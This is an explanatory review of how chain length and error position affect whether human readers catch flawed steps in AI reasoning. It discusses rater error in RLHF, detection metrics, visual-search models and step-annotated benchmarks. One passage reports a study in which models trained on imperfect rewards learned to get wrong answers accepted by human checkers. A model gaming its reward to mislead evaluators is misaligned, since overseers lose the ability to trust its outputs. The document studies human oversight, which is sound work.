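# How the length of a reasoning chain and the position of an error affect whether people find it

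## What it means to miss a flawed step

A reasoning chain is a written solution, divided into steps, that leads from a problem to an answer. Each step is usually a sentence or numbered line that a reader can judge right or wrong. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, write such chains for mathematics, science and programming problems, mainly because doing so improves their answers. People can also read the chains to check them, but they sometimes miss a step that is plainly wrong once someone points it out. It would be useful to know whether this happens more often in longer chains, and whether people are more likely to miss an error near the start than one near the end.

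### Why people check the steps

For many problems, a program can compare the final answer with an answer key, so nobody needs to read the chain. But Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) note in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that this kind of grading misgrades solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) found 24 such solutions among 237 that three AI models wrote to hard physics questions, though the error undermined the argument for the answer in only two. A proof has no short final answer to compare, so for *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematically trained annotators judge every step of 200 model-written solutions to mostly open-ended olympiad problems. Lightman and colleagues observe that without an easy way to check the answer, deciding whether a solution is correct is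 the same task as finding its first mistake.

Checking matters most when people's judgments are used to train the model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, another model learns to predict those ratings, and developers adjust the original model so that its outputs score higher. Raters may judge whole answers or single steps. Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, had people label steps as positive, negative or neutral, and used about 800,000 of these labels to train a model that scores reasoning. When a rater misses an error, a wrong solution earns a reward, and the model becomes more likely to produce similar ones.

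In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models on rewards that stood in for human approval, then gave people three minutes to judge each answer about a long text and ten minutes to judge each program. In one of the question-answering set-ups, people accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before the training and 65.1% after it. For programs, the figure rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The models had barely improved at the tasks. When models trained on true correctness were wrong, they misled people far less often, which suggests that the flaws in the reward caused the increase. The experiment is good evidence that weak checking feeds back into training, but it provides little evidence about length or position because people judged arguments and programs rather than numbered chains.

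Raters can also do harm by marking down a correct answer because they cannot follow it. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) mentions this failure along with the opposite one, in which raters reward a wrong answer because it looks convincing.

The harm from missed errors depends on whether they follow a pattern. Noise in human labels becomes noise in the reward, as *Rate or Fate?* (2026) puts it, and training can tolerate a fair amount of that. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of automatic checkers and concluded that random errors mostly slow learning, while wrong acceptances that a model can learn to trigger may stall learning or make it collapse. According to *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), the checker's overall error rate is a poor guide to which of these will happen. A test suite that accepts the same wrong program on every attempt rewards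 that program every time, so the error does not average out over training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined this case, although Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy on held-out problems did not suffer in that study.

The model controls the length of its reasoning chain. If raters miss more errors in long chains, a long wrong solution would earn more approval than a short one. The checkers in these experiments were automatic, so applying the results to people is an inference, but it is still a good reason not to rely on an average miss rate alone.

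### One problem and two flawed solutions

An example will help define the terms. A shop sells 12 boxes a day at $5 each for 6 days. It pays $40 a day in rent and 25% tax on its profit. How much does it keep?

| Step | Sound chain | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Boxes sold | 12 × 6 = 72 | 12 × 6 = 74 (first error) | 12 × 6 = 72 |
| 2. Income | 72 × 5 = 360 | 74 × 5 = 370 (inherited) | 72 × 5 = 360 |
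| 3. Rent | 6 × 40 = 240 | 6 × 40 = 240 | 6 × 40 = 240 |
| 4. Profit | 360 − 240 = 120 | 370 − 240 = 130 (inherited) | 360 − 240 = 120 |
| 5. Tax | 25% of 120 = 30 | 25% of 130 = 32.50 (inherited) | 25% of 120 = 30 |
| 6. Net | 120 − 30 = 90 | 130 − 32.50 = 97.50 (inherited) | 120 − 30 = 80 (first error) |

The first error is the earliest step that makes a false claim or an invalid inference. It is step 1 in Version A and step 6 in Version B. In *ProcessBench* (2024), a collection of mathematical solutions with human labels, the task has exactly this form: give the index of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if every step is sound. (The count there starts at 0, so the error in Version A would have index 0.)

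The first error in a chain may not be the one that makes the answer wrong. Yeadon and colleagues gave their annotators a physics case in which step 2 misreads the height of a drop and step 7 makes a separate mistake that determines the result. The first error is still the one in step 2. A chain can also contain an error and reach the right answer. If the writer of Version A had made a second mistake at step 2 and written 74 × 5 = 360, the chain would have ended at the correct $90, with its first error still at step 1.

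Researchers do not fully agree on what counts as an error. *ProcessBench* counts a missing justification as an error if it affects the validity of the solution. Yeadon and colleagues do not mark a plausible claim as false just because its support is incomplete, while Pandit and colleagues give no credit for a step with insufficient support. The same chain can therefore have its first error at different steps in different studies, a problem that arises with proofs but not with shop arithmetic.

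An inherited error is a later step that is wrong only because it uses the result of an earlier flawed step. Version A has four of them. Its rent calculation in step 3 is sound, since the rent does not depend on the number of boxes. Pandit and colleagues count every step that derives from a mistake as wrong, so under their rule Version A has five wrong steps. *AutoPRM* (2024) describes a cruder rule that marks every step from the first significant error onwards as incorrect, which would give six wrong steps, including the rent calculation. Lightman and colleagues supervise only up to the first wrong step. The number of wrong steps therefore depends on the labelling rule as well as the chain, so the first error is safer to compare across studies.

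The position of an error can be absolute, meaning the number of the flawed step, or relative, meaning that number divided by the length of the chain. In Version A, the error is in step 1 of 6, so its absolute position is 1 and its relative position is 1/6, or about 0.17. In Version B, the error is in step 6, so its absolute position is 6 and its relative position is 1.

### Detection, localization and false alarms

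Detection means saying that a flawed chain contains an error, whether or not the reader names the right step. Localization means naming the step that contains the error. Someone who reads Version A, stops at the odd-looking tax of $32.50 and reports a mistake in step 5 has detected the error but not localized it. A false alarm means reporting an error in a chain that has none, such as wrongly claiming that the sound chain should subtract the tax before the rent.

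In the training literature, Wen and colleagues call an accepted wrong answer a "false positive" because the positive verdict in their study is "correct". In a study of error-finding, the term would normally mean the opposite mistake, a false alarm.

A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. In the invented counts below, each reader checks 100 flawed chains and 100 sound ones.

| Reader | Errors reported in 100 flawed chains | Errors reported in 100 sound chains | Right verdicts out of 200 |
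|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90 | 80 | 110 |
| Ben | 70 | 10 | 160 |
| Someone who rejects everything | 100 | 100 | 100 |

On detection alone, Ana scores higher than Ben, and a person who rejects every chain without reading it scores higher than both. Ana's 90% mostly reflects suspicion, since she rejects sound chains nearly as often as flawed ones. A common remedy is balanced accuracy, the mean of the share of flawed chains that a reader rejects and the share of sound chains that the reader accepts. It gives Ana 55%, Ben 80% and the indiscriminate rejecter 50%, the same as tossing a coin. Real checkers can behave like the indiscriminate rejecter. One of the AI monitors that Yeadon and colleagues tested caught 97.2% of flawed solutions but accepted only 7.8% of sound ones, and a ranking by detection would have put it first of eight.

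Plain accuracy does not solve the problem when flawed chains far outnumber sound ones, or the reverse. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) showed each student nine flawed explanations and one sound one. Students who read ordinary text gave the right verdict 73.5% of the time and named the right step 66.1% of the time. A student who rejected all ten without reading them would have scored 90% on the verdict. With only one sound explanation per student, the 73.5% mostly measures how willing students were to say "wrong", so it does not mean that reading made them do worse. With the same mix, Ana would score 83% and Ben 72%, which reverses their order although neither has changed.

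In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) report separately how often participants located errors and how often they raised false alarms. With plain chains of about four steps, participants named the right step in 95.5% of the flawed chains and raised false alarms on 7.7% of the sound ones. These figures rule out the possibility that participants simply suspected every chain, but they rest on few judgments, because 50 participants each judged one plain chain in this part of the study. Participants could answer "No error", give a step number, or say "I cannot determine". Those who suspected an error but could not locate it had to guess a step or choose "I cannot determine", which does not count as a detection.

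Length distorts these measures because a longer chain gives readers more chances to object by mistake. Suppose a reader judges each step separately and wrongly objects to 2% of sound steps. If these mistakes are independent, the reader raises a false alarm on about 11% of sound six-step chains and about 22% of sound twelve-step ones. In a flawed chain, the same mistaken objections count as detections. A study without sound chains could therefore show detection rising with length even if readers were no better at finding the flaw.

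Longer chains have the opposite effect on localization, because they make a lucky guess less likely. A reader who knows that a chain of *n* steps is flawed and picks a step at random will be right 1/*n* of the time, which is 17% for six steps and 8% for twelve. If the reader reports only a share *D* of flawed chains, the rate of lucky guesses falls to *D*/*n*. Yeadon and colleagues correct for this by computing (*L* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), where *L* is the observed localization rate and *c* is the rate expected from guessing. For example, readers who detect 80% of errors and localize 50% have a corrected score of 42% in six-step chains and 46% in twelve-step ones, a slight improvement that the raw rate doesn't show.

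Readers who guess also don't choose every step equally often. A reader who blames the last step whenever something feels wrong will locate every error like Version B's and none like Version A's, and a researcher could mistake that habit for evidence that late errors are easier to find. Researchers could detect the habit by checking which steps readers blame in chains without errors. Some studies also count an answer as correct if it is within one step of the error, which favours errors in the middle of a chain because they have a neighbouring step on each side.

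### Length and position

Missing an error affects training differently from noticing that something is wrong but blaming the wrong step. If a rater approves Version A, training rewards the wrong net of $97.50. If the rater instead rejects it but blames the subtraction in step 4, the effect depends on the type of grading. When the rater is grading whole solutions, the mistake does no harm because the verdict is still right. When the rater is labelling steps under the rule in *AutoPRM*, steps 1 to 3 go into the training data as correct, including the error 12 × 6 = 74.

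Even careful readers often blame the wrong step. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, six annotators judged 18 physics solutions. Pairs of them agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step (64% if one step either way counted as agreement). The pilot was small and the physics hard, but the gap is wide. The same team sorts verdicts on flawed chains by whether the reader blamed a step before the first error, the error itself or a later step, or missed the error altogether. The error's position limits which of these mistakes are possible, since readers can't blame too early a step in Version A or too late a step in Version B.

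The question about length is whether readers detect and localize fewer errors as the number of steps grows, when the errors and the difficulty of each step stay the same. The question about position is whether, in chains of equal length, they catch an error at step 1 as often as a similar error at step 6. One reason to expect a difference is trust carry-over, in which readers check later steps less closely because earlier ones looked sound. Comparing Versions A and B would not be enough to test the effect of position, because one has a slip in multiplication and the other a slip in subtraction, and only Version A has inherited errors. Both slips are also inserted errors, which researchers put into a sound chain, and a model's own mistakes may be harder or easier to see.

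An experimenter also cannot change a chain's length without changing the error's absolute or relative position. If Version B grows from six steps to twelve and the error stays at step 6, the error's relative position falls from 1 to 0.5. Moving the error to step 12 keeps it at the end but doubles its absolute position. Any result about length therefore depends on which kind of position the researchers held constant.

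## What a longer chain does to the reader

Unless readers spend more time on a longer chain, they give each step less attention, which is the simplest reason to expect more missed errors. Visual inspection researchers have studied the same problem in people who search aircraft, circuit boards and medical images for defects. They did not design their basic formula for reading, but it shows how large an effect of length could be and what it would depend on.

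### Less time for each step

Suppose a reader looks at a flawed step for *t* seconds. In the standard model, the chance of finding the error is

1 − exp(−*t*/τ)

where τ (tau) is a number of seconds that is larger for subtler errors and slower readers. Someone who looks for exactly τ seconds finds the error 63% of the time. A reader who has *T* seconds for a chain of *n* steps, and gives every step the same time, spends *T*/*n* seconds on the flawed one. Detection is then

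1 − exp(−*T*/(*n*τ)).

Kee (2017), in *Survey of Visual Search Performance Models to Evaluate Accuracy and Speed*, credits the basic formula to Krendel and Wodinsky, who in 1960 treated a search as a series of independent glimpses. If each glimpse has probability *p* of finding the target, the probability that *k* glimpses all miss it is (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. Glimpses take roughly equal time, so the chance of missing the target falls exponentially with time. If a glimpse takes 0.3 seconds, as researchers often assume, a τ of 10 seconds means that each glimpse has about a 3% chance of success.

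The numbers below are an illustration, not an estimate. The reader has 60 seconds and τ is 10 seconds.

| Steps | Seconds per step in one minute | Detection in one minute | Detection at 15 seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 78% | 78% |
| 12 | 5 | 39% | 78% |
| 30 | 2 | 18% | 78% |

In the last column, the reader spends 15 seconds on each step regardless of the chain's length. Detection stays at 78%, although a 30-step chain takes seven and a half minutes to read. In this model, a longer chain lowers detection only when the reader spends less time on each step.

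The evidence for the formula comes from tasks much simpler than reading an argument. *What probability distribution describes search?* (2019) reports that Krendel and Wodinsky had observers of nearly equal skill look for a small bright spot on a plain background, and that the curve approximately fit trained soldiers' searches for military targets in rural scenes. Lin (1991) also notes that some investigations found a good fit. But a reader has to understand a step before noticing an error in it, and may have to go back to step 2 to judge step 9. If a longer chain means more rereading, τ grows with *n*, and even 15 seconds per step would not keep detection at 78%. The formula also leaves out inherited errors, which may give a reader more chances to notice a problem.

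Whether the reader works through the steps in order matters less. Inspection researchers distinguish systematic search, which never returns to a place until it has covered all the others, from random search, which may return to any place at any time. In *A variable-memory model of visual search*, Arani and colleagues proposed an intermediate model, in which the searcher tries to be systematic but forgets some of the places already covered. When a single look rarely finds the error, systematic and random search have almost the same detection rate, because the flawed step gets about the same total time either way. The difference is larger when a single look is likely to find the error. For example, if a reader has time for 20 looks at 12 steps, and each look at the flawed step finds the error half the time, systematic search finds about 67% of errors and random search about 57%. With either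 method, detection falls as steps are added. Kee reports that Melloy and colleagues showed this for random search in aircraft inspection tasks, where accuracy fell as the number of cells to search rose.

Suppose instead that the reader of a 12-step chain divides the 60 seconds unequally, spending 10 seconds on each of the first four steps and 2.5 seconds on each of the remaining eight. Average detection falls only slightly, from 39% to 36%, but the reader now catches 63% of errors in the first four steps and 22% of those in the last eight. A shortage of time can therefore produce what looks like an effect of position, even if the reader trusts the later steps no more than the earlier ones.

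Some errors stay hidden however long a reader looks. *What probability distribution describes search?* includes a ceiling on the detection curve because soldiers with unlimited time still often fail to find the target. Similarly, a reader who does not know that a theorem applies only to continuous functions may never notice that a chain misuses it. With a ceiling of 70%, the one-minute detection rates for chains of 4, 12 and 30 steps become 54%, 28% and 13%, and extra time cannot raise any of them above 70%.

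The same paper reports large differences between people. In an experiment with 42 observers and 69 simulated images, the best observers searched 75% to 85% faster than average. If readers of reasoning chains differ as much, the best would catch 60% of errors in the 12-step chain, compared with 39% for the average reader. The average reader would also catch 60% if the chain were cut to six or seven steps. If the better readers in a small study happened to get the long chains, this could easily hide an effect of length or create a false one.

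### When readers set their own pace

Most people who check an AI system's reasoning have no time limit. They probably take longer over longer chains, but there is reason to doubt that they take proportionally longer, because extra time has a cost and at some point it is better to stop. *Optimum speed of visual inspection using a systematic search strategy* is part of a line of research that models this decision by balancing the cost of time against the cost of errors, both for inspectors who set their own pace and for those who work to an imposed one. Kee describes how Drury and Chi tested similar models by having ten people inspect circuit boards under different defect rates and payoffs. The results supported the models.

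The same reasoning is easy to apply to a chain. Let *q* be the probability that the chain contains an error, equally likely to be in any step, *V* the value of catching it and *c* the cost of a second's reading. A reader who spends *t* seconds on each of *n* steps gains, on average,

*qV*(1 − exp(−*t*/τ)) − *cnt*.

The best choice of *t* leaves a miss rate of *cn*τ/(*qV*), as long as that is below 1. (Above 1, the reader does best not to check at all.) The miss rate is proportional to the number of steps, even for a reader who can take as long as they like and uses the time perfectly. If a reader does best to accept missing 5% of errors in a 4-step chain, the same reader should accept missing 15% in a 12-step chain and about 38% in a 30-step chain. Total reading time rises from two minutes to nearly four and then about five, but time per step falls from 30 seconds to 19 and then 10.

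This result depends on *q* staying the same. If every extra step brings its own risk of error, a chain with three times as many steps is roughly three times as likely to contain one, and the two effects cancel, so the reader should give each step as much time as before. A sensible reader's vigilance in long chains therefore depends largely on whether they believe long chains are more likely to contain an error.

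There is little direct evidence about reading time. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) reports an experiment that compared people who had sufficient time for a task with people who did not, and varied when they could use a language model. Those with sufficient time were better at judging relevance, trustworthiness and stance (*F*(1,381) = 23.29, *p* < 0.001). Among them, people who could use the model throughout scored 34.0% on judging trustworthiness, against 44.3% for those who had no access to it. The paper advises caution about that comparison because the effects were modest. The experiment supports the general assumption that hurried people evaluate worse, but it cannot provide a value for τ because the task did not involve finding a wrong step.

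### False alarms add up too

If a reader wrongly objects to 2% of sound steps, independently at each step, the probability of at least one false alarm in a sound chain of *n* steps is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. The next table combines this false-alarm rate with the limit of one minute per chain.

| Steps | Sound chains rejected | Flawed chains where the reader finds the error | Flawed chains rejected for any reason | Balanced accuracy |
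|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8% | 78% | 79% | 86% |
| 12 | 22% | 39% | 51% | 65% |
| 30 | 45% | 18% | 54% | 54% |

As chains grow from 12 to 30 steps, readers reject a slightly larger share of the flawed ones, but the share in which they find the actual error halves. At 30 steps, most rejections are objections to sound steps. Balanced accuracy keeps falling after 12 steps, almost to the level of guessing, but a researcher who recorded only whether people said "wrong" would conclude that length had stopped mattering.

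The 2% figure is reasonable for short, plain chains. Lim and colleagues found a false-alarm rate of 7.7% for such chains, or 2.0% per step. The other five formats in the study had false-alarm rates of 12.5% to 20.8%. The highest rate corresponds to about 6% per step, which would grow to about 50% over 12 steps if objections stayed independent. This extrapolates a long way from little data. The chains averaged 3.8 steps and varied too little in length to test the curve, and Lim and colleagues acknowledge that differences in length and wording between formats may partly reflect how they prompted the model.

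Independence is the weakest assumption here. If 7.7% of readers objected to everything and the rest never objected to a sound step, the false-alarm rate would be 7.7% for a chain of any length. Real readers presumably fall between these extremes, and to find out where, researchers would have to give the same people sound chains of different lengths.

Readers who notice that they are rejecting nearly half of all long chains may also start to require stronger grounds for an objection. To keep false alarms at about 8% over 30 steps, a reader would have to cut the rate per step from 2% to about 0.27%. Signal detection theory, the standard account of how people tell faint signals from noise, can be used to calculate how many more errors the reader would then miss. Suppose the suspicion a step arouses varies from step to step, but is three standard deviations higher on average for a flawed step.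 A reader who tolerates 2% false alarms per step will object to the flawed step 83% of the time. With the stricter standard, this falls to 59%. The example assumes unlimited time, so length can lead to missed errors even when readers aren't rushed. Kee describes models of this type in visual search, where both misses and false detections become more likely as the number of items grows.

### The claim that medium length is best

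One experiment has directly tested whether the length of an AI system's reasoning affects how well people spot that it is wrong. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, recruited 24 professionals aged 24 to 65 and showed each of them 15 questions adapted from the Watson-Glaser, a widely used critical thinking test. GPT-5 wrote a step-by-step analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion for each question. Participants had to say whether the model's response was correct and explain why, but did not have to answer the question themselves.

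In one item, the statement is that free speech is essential to modern democracy, and the question is whether this assumes that free speech has not always been important to democracy. The model's analysis is that the statement makes no claim about history, and its conclusion is that the assumption is unnecessary. This is one of the eight sound responses out of 15. In the other seven, the researchers left the analysis unchanged and put an error into the conclusion.

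The responses ran from 42 to 150 words, with a median of 70. After generating them, the researchers sorted them by word count into short, medium and long groups, then fitted a statistical model to estimate how often participants would judge each kind of response correctly. The estimates appear below with 95% confidence intervals, and the last row gives the balanced accuracy calculated from them.

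| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong responses rejected | 24.5% (12.7–42.2%) | 54.2% (36.2–71.3%) | 30.7% (16.9–49.1%) |
| Sound responses accepted | 71.5% (53.3–84.7%) | 81.1% (72.2–87.6%) | 79.5% (54.2–92.7%) |
| Balanced accuracy | 48% | 68% | 55% |

People caught about 25% of wrong responses when these were short, 54% when they were medium and 31% when they were long. Friedman and colleagues had predicted that people would do best with medium-length responses, and they describe the result as a potential "sweet spot". Participants rejected 24.5% of the wrong short responses and 28.5% of the sound ones, so their verdicts on short responses were no help in telling wrong from sound.

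The evidence for the sweet spot is limited. The seven flawed responses were split into three groups, so at least one group had no more than two, and one unusually hard question would make that whole group look bad. Each question also had only one response, so nobody saw the same question with a shorter or longer analysis, and an apparent effect of length may be due to differences between the questions.

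The statistical model included a random intercept for each question, which lets some questions be harder than others. Friedman and colleagues write that this avoids mistaking differences in difficulty for effects of length. It does make the estimates more cautious, but it cannot separate difficulty from length when every question appears at only one length. If the medium group happened to contain the easier questions, their easiness could look like an effect of length. The model had no random intercept for participants, although each made 15 judgments and some were presumably better at the task than others. The intervals around the percentages are therefore probably too narrow.

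The intervals are still wide. Those for medium and long responses overlap between 36% and 49%, and those for medium and short between 36% and 42%. Overlapping intervals do not rule out a real difference. In a rough calculation from the published figures that treats the estimates as independent, medium and short responses differ by about 2.3 standard errors, medium and long by about 1.8, and long and short by only about 0.5. The usual threshold for statistical significance is about 2. The evidence that medium responses beat short ones is therefore somewhat stronger than the evidence that they beat long ones, which is the comparison that matters for whether extra length makes errors harder to find.

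The position of the errors also limits the result. Every error was in the conclusion, so readers could catch it by noticing that the conclusion contradicted the analysis. Some did, including one participant who remarked that the breakdown seemed fine but that there was a "switch at the end". Finding a false step in the middle of an argument is different, because the later steps are consistent with the mistake. The position of the errors may also explain why the short responses did so badly, since a very brief analysis contains less that could contradict a wrong conclusion. This is a guess, and hard questions in the short group would explain the result just as well.

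Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate length from reading time. They had no record of how long people spent on each response, so their results can't be used to test the search model. A better experiment would use two or three lengths of each analysis, show different versions to different people, put errors in different places and time the reading. The researchers propose versions of 50, 100 and 150 words with the same content.

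### Longer explanations and confidence

An experiment with a stronger design for testing the effect of length measured readers' confidence in the answers, not whether they found errors. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to read a model's explanation and estimate the probability that its answer was correct. (*Nature Machine Intelligence* later published the study; UC Irvine, 2025.) The answers came from three models, and between half and two-thirds of the answers were correct. In the part of the study that varied length, 179 people each judged 40 answers.

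The researchers prompted the models to write long explanations, short ones, or no explanation beyond a phrase such as "I am not sure the answer is [B]". Long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. Different people saw different versions of each question, and each question appeared about equally often in each style. Hard questions therefore could not be concentrated in one length group, as they could have been in the experiment by Friedman and colleagues.

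People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in answers with short ones, with a Bayes factor of 25, meaning the data fit a real difference 25 times better than no difference. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this as the probability that a person rates a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.50. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the data fit no difference between these scores about four times better than a real difference.

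A reader who becomes more confident in right and wrong answers alike will reject fewer of both, so detection and false alarms both fall. If false alarms accumulate as in the table above, readers would instead reject more sound chains as length grows. Both effects may be real, with confidence dominating when people judge a paragraph as a whole and false alarms accumulating when they check a numbered chain step by step. In the experiment by Friedman and colleagues, people accepted 79.5% of long sound responses and 71.5% of short ones, which is more consistent with the confidence effect, but the intervals are far too wide to settle the question.

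Most participants in the Steyvers experiment could not have checked the explanations they read, so the result doesn't measure how often readers miss a faulty step. On the multiple-choice questions, participants chose their own answers after reading the model's explanation. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time and were right about as often as the models were (51% against 52% for one model, 45% against 47% for the other). Someone who knows enough to check an argument might use the extra detail in a long explanation to find the flaw, but this experiment had few such people.

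The extra confidence is probably misplaced, at least for the long reasoning traces that models write before they answer. *ShorterBetter* (2025) had two small reasoning models attempt each of 150 mathematics problems ten times. On problems that a model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, its wrong attempts were longer than its correct ones by an average of 5,541 tokens for the smaller model and 5,910 for the larger. (A token is a word or part of a word.) *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) also found that shorter traces for the same question were more often correct, partly because they contained less reasoning that the model had tried and abandoned. Accuracy improved substantially when the researchers removed these failed branches, which suggests that the branches had harmed the reasoning that followed.

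If readers face the same pattern, *q* in the earlier calculation rises with *n*, so a longer answer to a given problem should make them more suspicious, and they should spend at least as much time on each step as they would in a short one. But readers who become more confident as the text gets longer behave as if *q* were falling. This argument has a gap, because the correlation comes from traces thousands of tokens long, while the confidence result comes from explanations of about a hundred words. The correlation is also between answers to the same problem, and when problems differ, a solution may be long simply because the problem is hard.

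### Experiments with displayed reasoning

Some newer experiments vary how much of a model's reasoning people see. The largest, reported in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), had 752 participants act as hiring managers. They decided on each candidate, saw the AI system's recommendation and then decided again. The researchers randomly assigned them to see no reasoning, brief reasoning or extensive reasoning. The extensive version gave three lines of argument for the recommendation, and the brief version gave only the first.

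In the second half of the experiment, participants also saw a rating of each candidate's personality, which they knew the AI system did not have, so they had good reason to overrule it at times. They agreed with the AI system 77.3% of the time when it showed no reasoning, 81.3% when it showed brief reasoning and 81.7% when it showed extensive reasoning. Showing some reasoning increased agreement, but tripling the number of arguments made no detectable difference. The new information improved accuracy by 18.2 points when people saw no reasoning, but by only 16.2 points with brief reasoning and 15.0 points with extensive reasoning.

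This seems to conflict with the finding by Steyvers and colleagues that longer explanations raise confidence, but differences between the experiments could explain it. The extensive version reached the same conclusion as the brief one, so its extra text may have added little persuasive force. Participants had also committed to an answer before they saw any reasoning. The text appeared at 20 words a second, several times faster than people normally read, so some participants may not have taken in the second and third arguments. Chen, Gao and Liang animated the text to ensure that participants read it, but did not report checking whether they had.

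The hiring experiment also recorded whether people agreed with a recommendation, not whether they found a flaw in the reasoning behind it. A person could notice a weak argument and still follow a bad recommendation, or overrule a good one without reading the reasoning. The experiment is mainly useful here as a reason not to assume that trust rises steadily with length, since most of the rise may come with the first paragraph.

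*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) compares full traces with summaries of them, using problems in physics, chemistry and mathematics. This comparison is closer to how people encounter AI reasoning in practice, but it is less suited to isolating length because a summary can omit the flawed step, and readers then cannot find it. To isolate length, researchers would have to keep the flawed step word for word and add or remove only sound steps around it.

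### What people report about long traces

In practice, people struggle with traces far longer than any in these experiments. For *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) built a tool for inspecting traces of dozens to more than a hundred steps. Before designing it, they surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models, aged 21 to 31. Each read one trace containing errors, tried to find the faulty steps and their causes, and answered questions about the experience.

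Many of the nine said such traces were too long, repetitive and badly organized, and the researchers concluded that long traces cause "cognitive overload". Users also had trouble following the argument when the model went back and corrected itself, and several said this made it impossible to connect premises to conclusions. Some wanted to check claims against outside sources. These complaints are plausible, and *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports something similar from a different task, where people evaluating AI answers described an overwhelming mental load and relied heavily on surface cues such as length and formality.

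Chen, Sritharan and colleagues asked people what they found difficult but did not report how many errors those people missed. Feeling overloaded or comfortable does not show whether a reader found the error. Each person saw only one trace, so nobody could compare a long trace with a short one. The researchers were also looking for problems that a tool could solve, and they chose people who already inspected traces.

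In the survey, some users started by judging whether the model's plan was reasonable. Others went to the key assumptions and results, or looked for errors where the model kept repeating itself. They read the trace selectively, whereas in the search model above, the reader gives every step equal time.

Sampling can be better or worse than even reading, depending on how well people choose which steps to read. In the 30-step chain, with 60 seconds available and a τ of 10 seconds, a reader who spends 10 seconds on each of six steps will find the error 63% of the time if it is in one of them. Six steps picked at random have a 20% chance of including the flawed one, so overall detection is about 13%, below the 18% from reading everything quickly. Sampling does better only if the chance of including the flawed step is above about 29%. A reader who knows where models tend to go wrong might manage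 that, but would catch errors in the expected places and miss most of the others.

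## What step-annotated benchmarks reveal about human readers

Annotators who produce training data cannot skip through a chain as those users did, because they have to judge each step in turn. Their judgments make up step-annotated benchmarks, collections of reasoning chains in which people have marked steps as right or wrong. Researchers build them to train and test AI checkers, not to measure how often people miss errors. But the benchmarks contain far more human judgments than the experiments described so far, and disagreements between annotators give some idea of which errors are hard to find.

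### How annotators produce a first-error label

An annotator reads the problem, then marks each step of the chain in order as right or wrong. In most collections the annotator stops at the first wrong step, so nobody has to decide how to mark later steps that inherit the error. The annotator records either the number of that step or that the chain is sound. Several people usually mark the same chain, and the researchers combine their verdicts into one label.

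PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues published in 2023, set the pattern for step-annotated benchmarks. Its labelers were asked to mark a step as negative unless it was correct, reasonable and limited to computations that were easy to verify, so a correct step could be marked negative because it was too hard to check. *AutoPRM* follows an older rule from Uesato and colleagues (2022), in which annotators look for the first "significant" error, meaning a step where the reasoning is wrong or one that must be revised before the correct solution can be reached.

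Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, extended the method from mathematics to logic and symbol puzzles with the BIG-Bench Mistake collection. *ProcessBench* applied it to harder mathematics with expert annotators. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) assembled five collections. One of these, CELS, contains experts' judgments of every sentence in arguments about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. The annotators worked under quite different conditions.

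| Collection | Who marked the steps | What help they had | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | Labelers who had passed a screening test | The correct final answer, but no worked solution | About 10 marked steps per solution |
| BIG-Bench Mistake, four tasks | People with no special expertise | Written guidelines | Task averages of 5.0 to 11.7 steps |
| *ProcessBench* | People with doctoral-level mathematics | The correct answer and a worked solution | Group averages of 5.1 to 8.9 steps |
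| CELS | Lawyers, doctors and experienced Lojban users | The internet and sometimes colleagues | Averages of 10 to 13 sentences |

Lightman and colleagues withheld worked solutions so that labelers would not favour one route to the answer. *ProcessBench* gave its annotators worked solutions because they struggled without them. The annotators only had to find the wrong step in someone else's solution, but when they were unsure how to solve the problem themselves, they became hesitant and slow, and their marking got worse. So even mathematicians can find it hard to check a step when they don't know how the solution should proceed.

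### Agreement, difficulty and length

For *ProcessBench*, three experts first judged each solution. If they disagreed, the team added a fourth and, if needed, a fifth, until three agreed. The team discarded solutions on which no three of the five agreed. The table below gives the share of the remaining solutions on which the first three experts were unanimous. For a flawed solution, unanimous means that all three named the same step.

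| Source of the problems | Flawed: average steps | Flawed: first three agree | Sound: average steps | Sound: first three agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 5.3 | 66.7% | 5.1 | 95.9% |
| MATH (competitions) | 6.8 | 59.4% | 6.0 | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiads) | 8.9 | 52.8% | 8.7 | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiads) | 8.6 | 47.8% | 7.4 | 80.1% |

Agreement among the experts falls from the first row to the last as the problems get harder and the solutions mostly get longer. In the last two rows, OlympiadBench solutions are slightly longer than Omni-MATH ones, but the experts agreed more often on the OlympiadBench solutions. This weakly suggests that difficulty matters more than length, although the two groups of problems may differ in many other ways.

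These figures also overstate how often the experts agreed, because they leave out the roughly 30% of solutions that the team discarded. Across all four groups, the first three experts agreed on 66% of the remaining solutions, but on only about 46% of all the solutions they judged.

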